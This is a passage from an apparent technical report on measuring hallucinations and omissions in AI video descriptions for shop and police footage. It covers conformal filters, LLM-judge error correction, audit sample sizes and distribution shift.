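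In the *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report*, GPT-5.6 took a test of 8,000 questions using captions by a model called video-SALMONN-2. It answered 27.5% correctly and 3.1% incorrectly, and chose "not mentioned" for the other 69.4%. Checking each sentence of a caption against the recording could help with some of the incorrect answers, but not with the "not mentioned" ones, because it only tests what the caption says.

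### Searching every segment for what is missing

To find omissions, a checker has to start from the recording. One way is to ask a fixed list of questions about every segment, whatever the description contains. For the shop, the list might include "Does anyone touch the door handle?" A model answers from the footage, and a separate request checks whether the description mentions the event. If the model answers "yes" but the description doesn't mention the event, somebody should look at that segment.

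OmniEye already has most of the parts needed for this. Its first pass fills in fields for weapons and physical contact in every window. OmniEye also has at least 16 more specific searches, including ones for Taser use, handcuffing and foot pursuits. Each search has its own prompt and produces a verdict of yes, no or unsure. The model currently runs these prompts only on windows that the database search returns. Running 16 prompts on each of the 17,096 windows in the Rochester sample would require about 274,000 answers, though a single request could combine several questions.

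False alarms would be a bigger problem than the computing. If the model wrongly answered "yes" in 1% of windows, each question would produce about 170 false alarms in that sample, and for a rare event nearly all the alarms would be false. Naming an event in the question also makes a model more likely to report it, as POPE showed for objects. The list also covers only what its authors thought of, so it would not have helped with a person who sets down a bag and walks away unless someone had included unattended bags.

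The questions used to check a description should not come from the description itself. To improve police video captions, Gupta and colleagues used follow-up questions drawn from a list of details compiled after the first pass. These questions can bring out more about events on the list, but if the first pass leaves out a search of a car, nothing on the list would prompt a question about the car. That may be one reason even the most complete captions still missed many major events.

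The alternative is to have another model describe the whole recording without seeing the first description, and then compare the two. Keeping them separate matters because *Don't Read the Log* found that judges who read a supportive account tend to accept it. An event that appears in only one description was either omitted from the other or hallucinated. A targeted second look at the footage is useful at this point because there is a specific claim and time to check.

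The overlap between the descriptions also gives a rough estimate of what both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose that, after checking, one description contains six real events, the other contains five, and three appear in both. The second description found half of the first one's events, so it presumably found about half of all events:

estimated total = 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

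Together the descriptions contain eight different events, so about two are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that the two models miss events independently and that all events are equally easy to notice, and neither assumption is likely to hold. Both models will tend to report the fight in the middle of the frame and miss the hand at its edge, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both descriptions contained the same five obvious events, the formula would give a total of five, with none missing. People would have to watch some of the footage in full to find any events that both models had missed.

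## Audits and statistical limits on error rates

No automatic checker finds every error, so an operator also needs to know how many remain. Statistics can sometimes set an upper limit on that number, but this requires labelled examples or people who watch footage. The limit holds only while new cases resemble those examples or that footage.

### Dropping claims to meet a limit

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, set a limit of this kind on hallucinations in image descriptions. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns errors on past cases into a limit on errors in new ones. Their filter works in four steps:

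1. A language model splits a description into claims, each a single checkable statement.
2. A scorer rates how well each claim fits the image. In the results below, the scorer is CLIP, a small model that measures how similar a text and a picture are.
3. The operator sets a threshold, using a calibration set of descriptions whose claims already have labels (true or false).
4. The filter drops every claim in a new description that does not score above the threshold, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

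Suppose the operator has 400 labelled descriptions and accepts a 10% chance that a filtered description still contains a false claim. In each labelled description, the highest-scoring false claim decides how high the threshold has to be, because a threshold at that score removes all the false claims. The operator sorts these 400 scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

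Here n is the number of labelled descriptions, α is the accepted chance of an error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 400 and α = 0.1, k is 361. The guarantee is

P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

The limit depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new description is like another random draw from the pool that supplied the labelled ones. The highest score of any false claim in the new description is then equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions among the sorted scores, and in 361 of them (90.02%) the threshold removes that claim. The limit holds even with a bad scorer, but the filter then has to drop more true claims to meet it.

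In the shop clip, suppose the claims are that a woman leaves a box (score 0.9), that a man picks it up (0.6) and that he loads it into a van (0.7). With a threshold of 0.75, the filter removes the invented claim about the van but also the true claim about the man, so a reader no longer learns that anyone took the box. The description still omits the hand on the door handle, because a filter can only remove claims.

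Li and colleagues tested the filter on detailed descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. They split these at random 50 times, each time using 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and its labels agreed well with two people's labels on a sample of 1,182. The table shows the results for a 10% limit. The last column is calculated from published scores.

| Model | Descriptions with a false claim, unfiltered | Descriptions with a false claim, filtered | False claims removed | Removed claims that were true |
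|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 66% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 95% |

The filtered rates match the limit, apart from small chance differences. (The 87.8% figure is the share of descriptions with at least one false claim, although the paper's abstract presents it as an error rate of claims.) However, the filter met the limit mostly by deleting text, and the paper's comparison with random deletion implies that each model's descriptions lost more than 80% of their true claims.

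Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, report that the same filter removed every claim from 57% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, 65% of Phi's and 51% of Llama's. Li and colleagues count an empty description as correct because their measure of error excludes omissions. If 57% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions are empty and 10.2% contain a false claim, then a monitor who reads only the non-empty ones faces an error rate of about 24% (10.2 out of 43).

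### Better scores and a second look

Atabuzzaman and colleagues replaced CLIP with the model that wrote the description. They asked it, "Based on the image, is the following statement true?" and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. With this change, the share of empty descriptions fell from 57% to 25% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 30% to zero for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

Part of that improvement may come from an easier target. Their method limits the average share of false claims in the remaining text, so one false claim among ten counts as 10%, whereas Li and colleagues would count the whole description as wrong. The target was also nominally 10%, but after correcting for the many thresholds tried, the guaranteed limit is 17%, with 90% confidence. Most of the claims the method removed were true, from 59% for LLaVA-1.5 to 88% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

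Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, had software zoom in on parts of the image before discarding a borderline claim. They took one claim from each of 1,563 captions by LLaVA-1.5, and 20.6% of these claims were hallucinations. Under a guaranteed 10% limit on the error rate, zooming raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 34%. Even then, the software kept at most 43% of the true claims, and under a 5% limit it kept none.

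Adding a second look can also push the error rate above its limit. In a test with 3,000 claims, Xu and colleagues set the threshold using scores from the first look and then applied it to the scores after zooming. The error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits. In their method, zooming can raise a claim's score but never lower it, so more claims pass the old threshold, including false ones. An operator who adds a second look to a calibrated filter has to recalibrate it with the second look included.

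### Limits on omissions

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes a method for limiting omissions. The method scores the importance of each source sentence and calibrates a threshold so that the summary is likely to keep most of the important sentences.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied limits to both kinds of error in medical summaries. Its software marks sentences for a clinician to check rather than deleting text. The limits allowed a 15% chance that a summary contains an unmarked hallucination, and allowed an average of 15% of a document's omissions to go unmarked. To meet these limits on five sets of documents, the software marked 8% to 24% of the summary sentences as possible hallucinations and 26% to 72% of the source sentences as possible omissions. In a preliminary study with 75 reviews, clinicians found 60.3% of the omissions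 with the tool and 50.4% without it, and took no longer with it.

The same approach could work for video, with short segments in place of source sentences. But if the software marked 72% of the segments, somebody would have to watch most of the recording.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

When a judge model measures an error rate, its own mistakes distort the result. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. The correction uses two numbers from a sample that people have also labelled. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported events that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported events that it accepts. If the true unsupported-event rate is p, the judge will on average report

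observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Mustafa and Husain did not correct the 13.6% unsupported-event rate of their best police video pipeline, but the sample that people checked supplies the necessary numbers. The judge's sensitivity (24 of 25) and specificity (72 of 75) were both 96%. The corrected rate, which is a new calculation and not one of their results, is

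p = (0.136 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.096 ÷ 0.92 = 10.4%

Of 1,000 events, about 104 would be unsupported. The judge would flag 100 of those and 36 of the 896 supported events, 136 in total.

The sample was small, so the judge's true error rates could differ from 96%. The table varies one rate at a time, setting it to either end of its 95% confidence interval.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
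|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96% | 10.4% |
| 96% | 88.9% | 2.9% |
| 96% | 98.6% | 12.9% |
| 80.5% | 96% | 12.5% |
| 99.3% | 96% | 10.1% |

Specificity matters more because most events are supported, so even if the judge wrongly flags only a small share of them, these false alarms make up much of the observed rate. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. Here the interval runs from about 4% to 15%, even with a very large number of reported events. With only 59 reported events, 8 of them flagged, it runs from under 1% to about 23%.

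*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as they do for a judge that barely beats guessing. It can give a negative error rate for a very good system. A judge with 96% specificity flags about 4% of the events from a flawless system, so an observed rate of 3% would produce a corrected rate of about −1%.

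The correction also assumes the judge makes mistakes on new events as often as it did on the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, calls this assumption plausible but untested for some of the pairs. Mustafa and Husain deliberately included borderline events in their sample, so their judge may do better on ordinary ones. If its specificity is higher than 96%, the true rate is closer to 13% than to 10%.

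### Watching segments without a reported event

This correction does not address omissions, and some operators tell their judges to ignore them. Fox and colleagues print the prompt for a judge already in use on clinical notes, which includes instructions not to treat information missing from a note as an error or flag it.

To estimate how many events a system missed, people have to watch footage. Suppose an archive has 10,000 segments for which the system reported nothing. Auditors choose 300 at random, watch them in full and find no missed event. If 1% of the segments contained one, the chance of this result would be

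0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If auditors check 300 random segments from an archive of about 10,000 and find none with missed events, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n after n random cases without an error. About 100 segments in the archive could still have missed events at that limit. If the auditors find one such segment among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

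Tighter limits quickly become expensive, as the table shows for the same archive.

| Segments with missed events that auditors want to rule out | Segments they must watch without finding any |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | about 295 |
| 10 or more | about 2,590 |
| Even one | 9,500 |

These numbers assume that the auditors notice everything in the segments they watch. If they notice only 70% of the missed events, the limit after 300 clean segments is about 1.4% instead of 1%. A judge model used in place of the auditors could miss many more. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, put one judge's recall at about 20% and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate. At that recall, the limit after 300 clean segments would be about 5%, or 500 segments in the archive.

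### How losses build up over several stages

Auditors who compare the footage with the final text measure the whole pipeline at once. Separate figures for each stage can give a misleadingly good impression. Suppose frame sampling, captioning and summarising each keep 90% of the events that matter. If their errors are independent, the share of events that reaches the summary is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

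Each stage alone seems fairly reliable, but together they miss more than a quarter of the events. A conformal filter adds another stage. Under a 10% limit, Xu and colleagues' filter could have kept at most 43% of the true claims. If a filter kept that share here, only about 31% of the events would be left.

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose each of the three stages, tested separately on the same 100 events, loses ten. Together they keep 90 events if they all lose the same ten, and 70 if each loses a different ten. Stages that tend to fail on the same events therefore keep more events on average than the 73% expected if errors were independent.

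But the better average may not help a monitor, because the events that every stage misses are probably brief, poorly lit or unusual, such as a hand on a door handle.

### Rare events and sampling by risk

A random audit can easily miss rare events. Suppose the shop's system missed five attempts on the door handle, each in a different one of the 10,000 segments. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

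1 − 0.97⁵ = 14%

About six audits in seven would find nothing, even if those five were the only attempts and the system had missed them all.

Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more heavily where missed events are likely. Suppose they can identify 1,000 high-risk segments, perhaps from night-time recordings or a sensor on the door, and four of the five attempts are among them. If they watch 250 of these segments and 50 of the other 9,000, the chance of including at least one attempt rises to about 69% for the same amount of work.

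Auditors still have to choose segments at random within each group and weight the results. A missed event in the high-risk group represents four segments (1,000 ÷ 250), and one in the ordinary group represents 180 (9,000 ÷ 50). Watching fewer ordinary segments also weakens the limit for that group. If all 50 are clean, the upper limit is about 6%, which allows more than 500 affected segments among the 9,000. The audit is therefore better at finding attempts on the door, but worse at ruling out missed events in general.

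Auditors should choose footage to review using signs of risk that don't depend on the model, such as door sensors, complaints or emergency calls. If they relied on the model's own labels, such as OmniEye's "Boring", they would mostly watch events the model had already detected.

If a judge model does the labelling, the operator should also measure the judge's error rates separately in each risk group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction gives wrong estimates if the judge makes more mistakes on high-risk cases and the operator uses the judge's average error rates.

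A conformal limit is also an average over all descriptions. If 1% of descriptions concern weapons, a filter could leave a false claim in every one of them and still meet a 10% limit overall. The operator could calibrate a separate threshold for weapons, but by the formula for k, a 1% limit would require at least 99 labelled descriptions that concern weapons, and the filter may need many more to keep a useful amount of text.

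### Changed models and new cameras

These limits describe only the system tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the new one may make different mistakes and word them differently. Atabuzzaman and colleagues say their filter needs recalibration after any fine-tuning or change of version. An operator who uses a model through an online service may not know that it has changed, unless the service lets them stay on one version.

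In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter meant to remove false claims from the outputs of text models. When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs without a false claim could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more outputs empty.

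Errors in the calibration labels can cause a similar failure. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of their labels at random, the filter became stricter, and the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 77%. This made the output less useful, but the error rate stayed within the limit. A labeller who consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim is more dangerous, because the threshold may then be too low and the calibration data would not reveal it.

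A new camera changes the footage itself. It may have a different angle, more glare or a busier background than the cameras in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves how much a conformal guarantee can weaken in such cases:

P(limit holds for a new case) ≥ 1 − α − ρ

Here ρ is the total variation distance between the old cases and the new ones, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap at all. The paper is about optimization software, but the argument doesn't depend on the application. If 20% of new clips come from a camera unlike any in the calibration set and the rest are as before, ρ is at most 0.2, so a 90% guarantee could fall to 70%.

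*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes two kinds of partial remedy. One gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones, and the other keeps adjusting the threshold as new results arrive. Weighting works only if the calibration set contains some similar cases, and adjustment needs a steady supply of new labels. After installing a camera in the car park, the shop would need to label some of the new camera's clips and audit that camera separately, because 300 clean segments from the back door are no evidence about what the system misses among parked cars.
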